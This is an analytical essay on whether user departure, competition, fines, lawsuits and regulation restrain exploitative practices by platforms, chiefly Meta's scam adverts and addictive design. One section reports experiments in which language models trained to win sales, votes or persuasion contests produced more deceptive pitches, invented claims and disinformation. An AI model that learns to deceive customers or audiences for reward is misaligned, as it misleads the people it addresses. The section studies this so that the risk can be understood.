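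Mark Zuckerberg argued in court in February 2026 that people leave a platform when they have bad experiences on it. According to Michigan Public, he said people assume that Meta gains by taking up as much of their attention as possible, but asked why anyone having a bad experience would "keep using the product". He added that people who feel unsafe eventually join another community. Luciano-Adams reports that he also said overuse was not "good for us in the long term". A week earlier, Instagram's Adam Mosseri had testified that profitable decisions that were bad for users did not help the company "over the long run" (Fortune, 2026).

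### When exploitation is bad business

Suppose a user brings in $10 a month and has a 2% chance of leaving each month. The average user then stays for 50 months and brings in $500. A new feature raises the monthly income per user to $13 but makes people regret how they spent their evenings.

| | Income per month | Chance of leaving each month | Value of a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the feature | $10 | 2% | $500 |
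| With it, if many users mind | $13 | 3% | $433 |
| With it, if fewer users mind | $13 | 2.5% | $520 |

The feature is profitable if it raises monthly income by a larger percentage than it raises the rate at which people leave. Here income rises by 30%. A far-sighted company would therefore drop the feature in the second row, where the rate of leaving rises by 50%, and keep it in the third, where it rises by 25%.

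Even in the second row, the company could easily make the wrong choice, because a two-week A/B test would show income up by almost 30% and only about one extra user in 200 leaving.

### How Google measured users learning to ignore adverts

Google's search adverts provide the best evidence for Zuckerberg's argument. People who click on a disappointing advert rarely give up Google, but they may stop clicking on adverts, which costs Google money. This effect is hard to isolate because it takes months to develop, and the season, the advertisers and the software change in that time. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two ways Google's staff isolated it.

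In the first, they showed one group of users the normal adverts and another group a different set, often for about three months. Then they showed both groups the same adverts. Any remaining difference in how often people clicked had to come from what the groups had learned earlier.

The drawback was the wait, so the second method measured learning as it happened. Each day the staff picked a fresh random sample of people who normally saw the usual adverts, and switched them to the new version for that day only. They compared these newcomers with people who had been seeing the new version for weeks. Both groups saw the same version on the same day, so a gap in clicking again reflected experience. (In practice, "people" here means browser cookies.)

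The quality of past adverts turned out to matter most. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that users clicked less after seeing irrelevant adverts or landing on poor pages, and more after good ones. This can make showing fewer adverts more profitable. In an invented example, Google shows four adverts per search, each with a 2% chance of being clicked, and gets 80 clicks over 1,000 searches. If it keeps only the best two and their chance is 3%, it gets 60 clicks, which looks like a loss in a short test. If people then learn that the adverts are worth reading and the chance rises to 4.5%, Google gets 90.

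Google changed its search ad auction in 2011 to account for an ad's long-term effect on users. It also roughly halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues report benefited both users and the business. They work for Google, but their account is credible because the company gave up short-term revenue to act on the results.

The protection is weaker when a company personalises its adverts. If everybody sees a dubious loan advert, the sceptical majority learns to distrust the adverts around it, and Google has a reason to remove it. In the earlier auction example, the fraudulent scheme won only the slots shown to susceptible people, so the majority would never see it and would not learn to distrust the adverts around it.

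Social media users also seem to tolerate many adverts. In an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) with 1,810 Facebook users who installed a browser extension, hiding 82% of the adverts increased the time people spent on Facebook by only 6%. These users may have learned to ignore the adverts, as Google's users did, but the adverts drove few of them away.

### People who stay although they want to use less

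Companies at least see a loss when adverts annoy people, but overuse is harder for them to recognise as a problem because it looks like success.

The estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use comes from a 2020 experiment on about 2,000 American adults, which Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe in *Digital addiction*. They paid one randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks, and use fell by 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments stopped, this group still spent 12 fewer minutes a day on the apps than the comparison group, which suggests that part of their earlier use had been habit.

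Other participants received a tool for setting daily limits on their own apps, which took effect the next day. They got no reward for using it, but 89% did, and their app use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. People who will pay to be locked out of Instagram are still users, even though they use it more than they want to.

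One reason users stay may be that they would be worse off without the app, even if they lose something by overusing it. Allcott and colleagues estimated the loss from overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or 22 cents a day. That adds up to $20.3 billion a year across the United States, but estimates of what a single platform is worth to American users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion.

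Participants varied widely around the average. Self-control problems added less than ten minutes of app use a day for 22% of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The second group has the most to gain from leaving and probably finds it hardest. Participants also consistently underestimated their future use, so some people may stay because they expect to use the apps less next month.

The researchers recruited participants through Facebook adverts, and the sample was not representative of American adults, although reweighting it to match the population raised the estimate. The researchers also guided people through setting their limits, and a tool hidden in a settings menu would have had less effect.

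### How sessions can get longer and worse

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a model of how this can happen even at a company that wants its users to be happy. They treat each user as having two selves. An impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self decides whether to open the app and, when the impulsive self lets her, whether to close it. Four numbers describe the situation:

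- v is the average value of a video to the reflective self, until she has had enough.
- W is the value of what she could have done with the same time elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each video, that she still wants more.
- p is the chance that a video tempts the impulsive self into watching another one automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness", as with crisps.

They show that

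expected videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the videos she wants. The second covers those she watches after she has had enough, each of which lowers her benefit by W. If her expected benefit is negative, she doesn't open the app.

Let v be 1.5, W be 1 and q be 0.9, and suppose the company makes its videos steadily more moreish without making them any better:

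| Chance that a video tempts her into another (p) | Videos watched | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 5 |
| 50% | 11 | 4 |
| 75% | 13 | 2 |
| 83.3% | 15 | 0 |
| 90% | 0 | 0, because she stays away |

The user's viewing peaks at the point where she gets no value from it. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens when only moreishness changes.

The user in this model foresees everything and leaves as soon as the app makes her worse off, just as Zuckerberg said unhappy users would. Because she would leave, the company can't make her worse off than if she had never opened the app, but it can still take away everything she gained by opening it.

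Better videos could produce the same viewing figures. If the company raised q to 0.933 and left p at zero, she would also watch 15 videos, but her benefit would be 7.5. An A/B test that measured only session length could not tell the two changes apart. (In reality they often come together, since a gripping video can also be a good one. Viewing and benefit then rise together for a while before they separate.)

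The formula also implies a risk for vulnerable people, because an app can hold users longest when they have the worst alternatives. Suppose a lonelier user has little else to do, so her W is 0.5. The company can raise p to about 95% before she stays away, and by then she watches 30 videos.

### What happened when users saw fewer toxic posts

If the model is right, some content keeps people on a site without making them better off. Insults and abuse are a plausible example. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues recruited 742 people to install a browser extension. For six weeks, the extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from about half of the participants, chosen at random.

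The extension removed about 7% of what these users would have seen. They spent 9% less time on Facebook, where they saw 27% fewer adverts, and more time on other websites, such as Reddit. A platform that removed the same kind of content from its feed would lose advertising space and some of its users' time to rivals.

In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. There was some evidence that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one, but there was no such difference for posts that merely contained swearing. So hateful posts may hold people's attention while making them worse off, though the evidence that they make people worse off is weak.

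In a later experiment, however, reported in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic posts from users of Facebook, X and Reddit, and the users' symptoms of anxiety and depression got worse. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding random harmless posts had no such effect. The users who lost the toxic posts also felt lonelier, perhaps because many of those posts came from people they knew or agreed with.

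If that result holds up, some of the time lost in the first experiment may reflect something users valued. That experiment is still good evidence that toxic posts are profitable, but it can't establish that platforms profit from them at users' expense.

### Staying because everyone else does

People may also stay on a platform because their friends are there. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn et al., 2025) studied this among college students who used TikTok and Instagram. According to Allcott and colleagues' summary, users appear to benefit from social media when researchers consider each person separately, but the benefit becomes a loss when researchers also count the harm to people who are left out.

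Suppose a student would want $50 to give up Instagram for a month while her friends stayed on it, but would pay $10 to have the whole group, including her, give it up. Much of the $50 would compensate her for missing out, so it overstates how much she values the app, which she would rather did not exist.

Instagram would never learn this from her behaviour, because she can only choose whether to leave by herself. A better rival would also struggle to win her over, since it would have to attract her friends at the same time. This hold over users may be weakening as feeds fill with strangers' videos, which are just as watchable without friends on the app.

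### Why an honest rival may not win customers

An honest competitor may not profit from exposing a company that exploits its customers, even when those customers can switch individually. Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson explained why in *Shrouded Attributes* (2006), using a model of products with a hidden extra cost, such as a cheap printer that needs expensive ink.

In a simple example with invented figures, a bank account costs £60 a year to run and overdrafts cost the bank nothing. Half the customers are naive and pay £80 a year in unexpected overdraft fees. The other half avoid the fees by watching their balance, a nuisance they would pay £10 to be rid of. The fees bring in an average of £40 per customer, so competition pushes the annual charge down to £20.

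An honest bank with no overdraft fees has to charge £60. It runs an advert warning customers about its rivals' fees, and a naive customer believes it. She now has three options:

| Option | Yearly cost to her |
|---|---|
| Stay and keep paying the fees | £20 + £80 = £100 |
| Move to the honest bank | £60 |
| Stay and watch her balance | £20 + £10 = £30 |

After seeing the honest bank's advert, the customer stays with her old bank and watches her balance. The honest bank has paid for an advert that saved her £70 but won it no customers. Her old bank has no reason to warn her either, since it would lose £80 a year. Competition has removed the banks' excess profits, but naive customers still pay for careful customers' cheap accounts.

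The result depends on how easily an informed customer can avoid the fee. If watching her balance were more trouble to her than paying £40, she would move to the honest bank. The same may be true of the indebted tenant, who goes overdrawn because he has no money, however closely he watches his account. A warning doesn't help him avoid the fees, so the honest bank could attract him if it wanted a customer in his position.

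### When rivals compete for attention

Competition can worsen exploitation when apps are free, because they compete for users' time rather than on price. In *Addictive Platforms* (2023), Shota Ichihashi and Byung-Cheol Kim model companies that choose how addictive to make their services. In their model, people gain less from joining a more addictive service, but once they have joined, they find each additional minute harder to give up.

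Ichihashi and Kim find that when attention is scarce, more competition can lead to worse services. If someone has two free hours in the evening and there is only one app, it will get most of those hours anyway, so it gains little by making itself more addictive. If there are two apps, each can become more addictive to take time from the other. Ichihashi and Kim also find that limiting use or letting companies charge for their services can make those services less addictive. The two-hour cap in Meta's settlement with the states is such a limit, though at first it covers only Meta's own apps.

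*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu et al., 2025) presents a model in which some products have a "glossiness" that makes them look better than they are. Users discover the true quality only gradually, but a platform with enough data can tell from the start which products are glossy.

If a bad product's misleading appeal fades quickly, the platform earns more by offering good products, so its knowledge helps users. A useless search result, for example, disappoints people within seconds. If the appeal lasts, the platform earns more by offering bad products that look good, such as an investment fraud that can look like a success for months. A larger range of products can make this worse by giving the platform more of these bad products to choose from.

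Neither theory shows how often real companies behave this way, but both are useful for identifying what to measure, such as how long customers take to discover a bad purchase.

### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou used language models to test whether the pressure to win customers encourages deception. They found that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing.

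The experiment used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 1,024 electronic products from Amazon, a model wrote competing sales pitches, instructed to stay true to the product description. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 customers with different personalities, who commented on the pitches and chose one.

El and Zou trained the models in two ways. One method trained each model to imitate the pitches that most customers had preferred. The other also trained it to predict the customers' comments, so that it could learn what had appealed to them. Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new products, and GPT-4o checked the pitches for misrepresentation.

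| Model and training | Sales won against the untrained version | Deceptive pitches, before → after | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, choices only | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% | 57% |
| Qwen, choices and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% | 40% |
| Llama, choices only | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% | 6% |
| Llama, choices and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% | 14% |

The two headline numbers come from different kinds of training. Llama won 6.3 percentage points more than an even split after the first kind, and its deceptive pitches rose by 14.0% after the second. That rise is small in absolute terms, from about 23 pitches in 1,024 to about 27. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of those checks the trained and untrained models had identical rates of deception.

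El and Zou found better evidence when they repeated the experiment with customers defined by age, sex, education, income and where they lived. With comments included in the training, Llama won 57.1% of sales and its deceptive pitches rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, with a clear gap in all three checks. Across both audiences, deception increased in all eight sales comparisons, so the direction of the effect is fairly convincing, but its size is very uncertain. Qwen's results with the first audience also suggest that deception can increase without raising sales much.

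The deceptions themselves were mostly mundane. One trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone.

El and Zou ran similar contests for votes and for likes on social media. Across the three settings, various kinds of harmful behaviour increased in 18 of 20 comparisons with the first audience and in 13 of 20 with the second. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose by 188.6%, while Llama's fell under the same training.

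The researchers also showed people pairs of sales pitches, one from a trained model and one from its untrained version, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), so what the model learned from simulated customers also worked on humans, at least by this measure. Nobody spent any money, and the test did not establish whether the deceptive pitches were the persuasive ones.

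The experiment also left out the customer reactions that the optimistic argument relies on. A customer could not receive the watch case, find that it wasn't silicone, return it and warn others. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise invented claims. They did not train a seller without a rival for comparison, so their results are better evidence about training models to sell than about competition between companies.

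Newer experiments have found larger effects from the same kind of training. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to play prosecutors and persuade a simulated juror, using evidence from historical London trials. They rewarded the models only for changing the juror's mind. Against a stubborn juror, the models' invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. Honest tactics such as logical argument were also associated with greater persuasion, but the reward didn't distinguish them from invented claims.

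In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained a model to bargain for profit, and it got better deals but became less honest. Training buyer and seller together favoured the seller and made their combined gain smaller than before training. Neither the simulated jurors nor the simulated buyers had later dealings in which they could punish a lie.

### Where the threat of leaving works

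Losing users is a strong deterrent when people notice the harm quickly, blame the right company and have somewhere better to go. Google's search adverts nearly meet these conditions. People judge an advert within seconds of clicking on it, and they can punish Google by ignoring the next one, without giving up the search engine.

The threat of losing users is a much weaker check on scam adverts on Facebook. Victims may not discover the fraud for months, may blame the fraudster rather than Meta, and have friends on the site, which gives them a reason to stay. Gamblers may know that they are losing, but a compulsion can keep them playing. A year or two of heavy losses can earn the company more than a decade of small losses would, so the prospect of a gambler eventually leaving is not much of a deterrent.

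Competition helps if customers can compare what matters to them before they choose. It can make things worse if companies compete for attention, or for a single sale to someone who can't check the claims, though the evidence for that comes mostly from theory and simulations.

A company that believes its long-term interests protect vulnerable users could test this with Google's method. A gambling company, for example, could send fewer offers to a random half of the customers who show signs of a gambling problem, and follow both halves for two years. If the half that got fewer offers brought in more money, protecting them would be profitable. If it brought in less, the company would know how much it was earning by not protecting them.

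## What has happened when outsiders tried to change the incentives?

A company that ran such an experiment might find that protecting vulnerable customers loses money. Governments, courts and victims can then try to make exploitation cost more than it earns, or restrict the systems that produce it. They have tried both with scam adverts on Meta's platforms. The leaked documents record what Meta's staff expected some of these efforts to cost.

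### Fines compared with gains

According to the Reuters stories collected by the Pulitzer Prizes, Meta's staff were certain the company would be fined over scam adverts and expected penalties of up to $1 billion. A document from November 2024 put Meta's income from scam adverts with "higher legal risk", such as those impersonating a brand or a public figure, at $3.5 billion every six months. At that rate, Meta would earn back the $1 billion in 52 days. According to the same document, the company's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that this was company policy.

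A penalty makes it profitable to stop if

p × F > G

where p is the chance of the penalty, F is its size and G is what the company would lose by stopping. A certain $1 billion against $3.5 billion plainly fails. But G is smaller than the revenue from scam adverts, because other adverts would fill the empty slots. The table shows how likely a penalty would have to be, each year, to outweigh a year's gain. The 90% is an invented figure.

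| Size of penalty | If Meta lost the full $7 billion a year | If other adverts recovered 90% of it |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Never enough | 70% |
| $12 billion | 58% | 6% |
| $25 billion | 28% | 3% |

Even a $1 billion fine might deter Meta if it came every year and the replacement adverts were good enough. In practice, a company may be fined only once, after several years of gains.

At a London conference in early 2026, Meta's security policy manager, Rima Amin, called the 10% estimate a misinterpretation and said "real scams" might have made up 3–4% of the company's revenue in 2024, according to The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads* (2026). That is $5 billion to $7 billion, so her figure hardly changes the calculation.

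The $12 billion in the table is roughly the maximum fine under the EU's Digital Services Act, 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The $25 billion is what a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay in October 2026 for misleading Facebook users about privacy and content moderation. That case was not about scam adverts, but it shows how a penalty can grow when it applies to each violation separately. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that the jury found 43.9 million violations, which at the maximum of $5,000 each came to $219 billion before the judge reduced the total.

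The final amount works out at about $570 per violation. Meta earns roughly an eighth of a cent each time it shows a high-risk scam advert. If each showing counted as a violation, a court could cancel Meta's revenue from these adverts by imposing a $570 penalty on one showing in 445,000.

Meta is appealing, and its chief legal officer told ABC News that the ruling made it "all but impossible" to do business in the state (*Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion*, 2026). Penalties this large could push a company to leave a small market or block anything doubtful. But Meta can afford this one. The $25 billion equals about five weeks of its advertising revenue, which was $63.1 billion in the third quarter (Rijo, *Meta's ad revenue gains 26%*, 2026).

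### What it costs to know who is advertising

A ban does little if the advertiser can come back the next day under another name. A customer needs only an account to buy most adverts on Meta, and opening one takes an email address or phone number, a name and a date of birth. Universal advertiser verification requires a platform to check every advertiser's identity before it runs their adverts.

Meta's staff estimated that verifying all advertisers would cost about $2 billion to introduce and up to 4.8% of total revenue, according to a Reuters investigation republished by Interaksyon as *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026). On 2024 revenue, 4.8% is $7.9 billion. Some of the lost revenue would come from scammers, whom the measure is meant to keep out, and some from honest businesses that couldn't or wouldn't complete the check. Managers also worried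 that Meta might sell fewer of its paid badges for verified businesses, which cost up to $349.99 a month, if everyone had to pass a check anyway.

Meta believed it could start verifying advertisers in any country in less than six weeks. It also had reason to think verification would help, since a 2022 analysis found that seven in ten new advertisers were promoting scams, banned goods or shoddy products. (Stone said Meta regularly closes accounts like these, sometimes on their first day.) Staff planned to announce universal verification in the first half of 2025, but postponed the announcement and then cancelled it. A document recorded that the leadership had changed its mind but did not include a reason.

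The usual objection to checks is that they burden small advertisers. A company that verifies advertisers for Google quoted Meta at least $20 per advertiser. A $20 fee would add 40% to the cost for a café that spends $50 on a single campaign, but 0.4% for one that spends $5,000 a year. Meta could pay the fee itself, though it would then lose money on some of its smallest customers. Delay may matter as much as the fee. Meta said it turned the vendor down because the process took too long, regardless of price.

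Meta (2026) announced in March that it wanted verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of the year. The share had risen from 55% in 2024 to 70%. The remaining 10% would come from low-risk businesses "like your local ice cream shop". When The Record asked why the goal was not 100%, Meta said verification works best as part of a "multi-layered, risk-based approach".

That is reasonable if Meta can tell which businesses are low-risk. But 10% of its 2025 revenue is about $20 billion, more than the $16 billion its staff had projected it would earn from scams and banned goods in 2024. The company could reach its goal without verifying any scammers. A target of verifying everyone in the categories where fraud is common would be harder to meet without verifying scammers.

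### Taiwan's fines and where the adverts went

In 2023, after a surge in investment scams, Taiwan ordered platforms to verify advertisers of financial products. Meta asked for more time, got it, and still did not satisfy regulators. In 2024 the regulators extended the requirement to all advertisers and told Meta it would pay $180,000 for every unverified scam advert.

Meta's staff calculated that fines for failing to comply in Taiwan would exceed the company's entire profit there, and that leaving the market would be cheaper. About 18% of its advertising in Taiwan, worth $342 million a year, broke Meta's own rules on false advertising or banned products. At $180,000 each, fines on 1,900 adverts would have cancelled out that revenue. Meta rushed to comply before the deadlines. Taiwan fined it only about $590,000 in 2025, for four violations, so the threat of larger fines evidently influenced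 Meta more than the fines it received.

Fines this large could also make a platform refuse honest customers. An advert that brings in $50 is not worth running if it has more than a 0.03% chance of leading to a $180,000 fine. Taiwan reduced this problem by tying the fine to whether Meta checked who its customers were, which the company could do without perfectly predicting who was a fraudster.

The results depend on who measured them. In Meta's tests, verification immediately cut scam adverts by as much as 29% in the countries that required it. Taiwan's digital ministry credited its stricter rules with a 96% fall in adverts for investment scams and a 94% fall in adverts for impersonation scams. The ministry counted particular kinds of scam over a longer period, and it had also introduced AI scanning of Meta's adverts and a fraud-reporting website.

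The lower figure is plausible for verification alone. Meta found that unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones. If that means twice the rate, and half of all adverts came from unverified advertisers, bringing the unverified advertisers down to the verified rate would cut problematic advertising by a third. Verified advertisers can still cheat, or rent out their accounts to people who do, as the Chinese agencies did for the Reuters reporter.

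Some of the harm also moved abroad. A March 2025 document said that revenue from adverts blocked in Taiwan was "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries", and staff noted, "This would go for harm as well." Suppose a scammer budgets $9,000 for adverts in Taiwan, Japan and Malaysia. If Meta blocks the adverts in Taiwan, its delivery system can spend the full budget in the other two countries. People in Taiwan are safer, but Meta still earns $9,000 and the scammer may find just as many victims.

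It is unclear how much of the harm moved to other countries, so the worldwide benefit of Taiwan's law could be anywhere from small to substantial. A platform could prevent the most obvious cases of this by blocking an advertiser everywhere once it fails a check in one country. Staff warned in notes prepared for Mark Zuckerberg that other governments were likely to crack down too if scams moved to their countries. Neither Reuters nor Stone could establish whether he received the notes.

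### How Meta answered pressure from Japan

In 2024, Japan pressed Meta about scam adverts but had not yet required it to verify advertisers. Japanese regulators judged the company partly by searching the Ad Library, Meta's public database of adverts, for obvious scams. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan searched for there, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted the fraudulent adverts they found.

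Meta staff described the aim of the effort as making scams "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 in a week, and none in the last four days of the effort. A prominent legislator said publicly that fraudulent adverts were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the rules Meta had feared.

Stone said this wasn't misleading, because Meta also deleted the adverts from its platforms, and fewer scams in the library meant fewer scams overall. The deletions did protect some people. But suppose Meta was running 10,000 scam adverts in Japan and the regulators' usual searches would find 500 of them. If staff deleted those 500, the searches would come back clean with 95% of the scams still running. The regulators were judging the number of scams by their search results, and Meta cleaned up the results faster than it removed the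 scams. Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called it "regulatory theater". Regulators could avoid the problem by inspecting a random sample of the adverts people saw, instead of searching for words that the company can guess.

Meta then built keyword lists for other countries and added the tactic to what its documents call a "general global playbook". The playbook also sets out how to delay compulsory verification:

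1. A year before the expected rules, offer a voluntary scheme and ask for time to let it work.
2. After six months, require verification only from "new and risky" advertisers.
3. If the government makes verification compulsory for everyone, ask for an extension.

In Hong Kong, Meta's staff helped regulators draft a voluntary anti-scam charter. A Meta lobbyist wrote in July 2025 that the charter contained no new commitments, and that officials had relaxed rules that would have forced the company to verify financial advertisers. Google also signed, and said it did so because the charter would benefit customers.

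Stone disputed that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation. He called verification "not a silver bullet" and said the company had set aggressive targets for the countries with the most scams. Gradual rollouts can be sensible, and Meta's verified share did rise. But if staff believed they could introduce verification in six weeks, it is hard to see why a government should wait more than a year for it.

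### Suing over scam adverts in the United States

Section 230, part of a 1996 US law, generally protects platforms from liability for content that someone else created, but it does not protect a platform that helped create the content. In March 2026 a federal judge in California, Richard Seeborg, applied this distinction to two suits over "pump-and-dump" schemes, in which fraudsters promote a cheap share and then sell their own holdings to the victims.

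In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors alleged that Meta's generative AI had produced text and images for the fraudulent adverts. Judge Seeborg declined to dismiss the suit under Section 230. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, two financial advisers whose likenesses the scammers had stolen complained that Meta's algorithms had amplified the adverts. Seeborg dismissed that suit because he regarded the algorithms as neutral tools that the scammers had misused, according to *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog.

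On this reading, the law shields from liability the part of the system that most affects the indebted tenant. He could not sue Meta over the auction that selected him as likely to respond, but he might be able to sue if Meta's software had written the ad's headline.

The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter object to the *Bouck* ruling. They argue that Section 230 should cover an AI tool's output too, because the tool depends on what the advertiser types in and works the same way for honest and dishonest customers. The Reuters reporter's test shows a weakness in that argument. He provided the idea, a pitch about high returns, but Meta's tool added the appeal to people short of money.

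Meta also argued that it could not have known about the fraud because software had reviewed the adverts. Seeborg rejected this, writing that the company had chosen to use that software and could not plead ignorance because of it. Eric Goldman, a law professor who has long studied Section 230, thought the judge had dealt too superficially with when a machine "knows" something.

The investors' success lasted less than three months. To get past Section 230, they had argued that Meta helped make false statements. Meta replied that a suit about false statements that led people to buy shares belongs under federal securities law, which bars such class actions under state law. In June, Seeborg agreed and dismissed the case. A month later, another judge dismissed two similar suits, in which investors alleged losses of nearly $30 million, according to Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam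 Ads, For Now*.

The financial advisers did no better with a second attempt. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit* that they dropped their claims about the adverts and now concede that the impersonation happened only in WhatsApp chats. In August the judge called Meta's arguments for dismissal "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*.

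Two other cases may go further. In 2024, a ruling allowed a suit by the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest, whose face appeared in fraudulent cryptocurrency adverts, to proceed despite Section 230. Each side must now hand over evidence, American Banker reports. Goldman told the publication that he regards this ruling and *Bouck* as outliers. *Meta sued over crypto fraud* (Kitson, 2026) reports that three people who lost money in crypto scams also sued Meta in September 2026, alleging that its AI tools produced hundreds of variants of adverts optimised to reach vulnerable users. They might avoid the obstacle the investors faced, since the securities law in question mainly covers shares listed on national exchanges.

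Another approach is to sue Meta over its own statements. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) did so in April on behalf of Facebook users in Washington, D.C., alleging that the company misled them about its role in fraud. The group is seeking damages, Meta's illegal profits and a court order. Meta invoked Section 230 in this case too, and in July the group was still contesting that defence, according to MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026).

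Courts have disagreed about what Meta promised in its terms of service. Judge Seeborg found that the terms imposed duties on users but only stated Meta's aspirations. *Court Fetishizes Facebook’s TOS Statement That It Takes “Appropriate” Content Moderation Actions* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that another court, in *Calise v. Meta*, thought Meta might have broken a promise to "take appropriate action" by letting known scammers return. In September 2026, Meta told a federal appeals court that its terms do not promise "the impossible task" of protecting every user from misleading content, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026). If Meta wins, companies may have more reason to make vague promises than to make specific ones and keep them.

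Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam adverts on 22 October 2026, five months after Santa Clara County sued. One advert the state cites promised to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days and ran in more than 2,000 versions. The state wants a penalty for each violation, refunds for consumers, the return of Meta's profits and a court-appointed monitor, according to *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026). Returning the profits would remove the gain, and adding penalties would make fraud unprofitable even if Meta expected to escape punishment fairly often.

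None of these suits had won damages by early December 2026, so their power to change Meta's behaviour is untested. Meanwhile, Meta's revised terms, in force since 30 October, make advertisers "solely responsible" for what its AI creates or changes in their adverts, including through features that Meta switches on itself, according to Adweek's reading, reported in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk* (Rijo, 2026). Fraud victims never signed these terms, and a scammer who has vanished will not pay Meta's damages, so the cost would fall mainly on honest advertisers.

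Wider liability would also make Meta more cautious about whom it lets advertise. As shown earlier, its 95% threshold for banning makes sense if wrongly banning an honest advertiser is as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters in place. If liability made each fraudster five times as costly to Meta, the threshold would fall to 79%. Meta would catch many more fraudsters, but about one in five of the advertisers it banned near the new threshold would be honest. A quick appeal to a human reviewer would reduce the harm to honest advertisers, but it would cost money.

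### Limits on profiling in Europe

Fines and lawsuits make bad outcomes more expensive for a company, while some rules restrict what it may optimise or which data it may use. The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since 2023, bans adverts based on profiling when a platform knows with reasonable certainty that the user is a child, or when the profiling uses sensitive data such as health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. Unlike the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, these rules apply even when significant harm is unlikely.

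Outsiders have changed some behaviour. In Europe, large platforms stopped letting advertisers target children with personalised adverts. In 2024 LinkedIn also stopped letting advertisers in Europe target people by the groups they had joined, after campaigners complained that membership could reveal sensitive facts. It is harder to establish whether children or other vulnerable people are better off as a result.

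The ban on profiling children covers only adverts, not the rest of the feed. A platform can still use a 14-year-old's behaviour to choose videos that keep her watching, then show her adverts that aren't based on profiling. The largest platforms must offer a feed without profiling, but users have to choose it. The $17 billion youth settlement in the United States goes further here by directly limiting hours of use.

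The tenant gets even less protection, because debt is not on the list of sensitive data. Banning particular kinds of data may not work well when a model can find a substitute. In the experiment with simulated users, the chatbot learned to single out gameable people by their favourite colour. A platform that removed every field marked "health" could still learn that people who search for certain products at night respond to certain adverts.

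In *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, Nils Wernerfelt and colleagues found that the typical cost of winning a customer through Meta would rise by about a third if stricter limits cut off advertisers' data on what people do on other websites. A little-known new business may depend on this data more than a famous brand does.

The European Commission plans to address addictive design, manipulative interfaces and unfair personalisation in a Digital Fairness Act. It held a public consultation in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text, so the act is untested and its contents could change a good deal. Businesses object that it would overlap with existing consumer, privacy and platform laws. Consumer groups reply that those laws leave gaps, and the tenant's debts seem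 to fall into one.

### The American rule that never took effect

The most direct attempt to regulate an objective came from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees financial markets. In July 2023 it proposed a rule for stockbrokers and investment advisers that use software to predict or guide what investors do. The rule would have required each firm to check whether its software put the firm's interests ahead of investors' and, if so, to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect. Disclosing the conflict would not have been enough.

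Suppose a trading app earns money on every trade and learns that one customer trades more after a notification about falling prices. The proposed rule would have let the app send him useful alerts but barred it from choosing them to increase its own income at his expense.

Critics said the definition of the software was broad enough to include an ordinary spreadsheet, and that firms might abandon useful tools to avoid the cost of checking them. They also argued that disclosure and existing duties to act in a client's interest were enough. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, so nobody knows whether it would have protected investors or only created paperwork. It would not have applied to social media or gambling companies.

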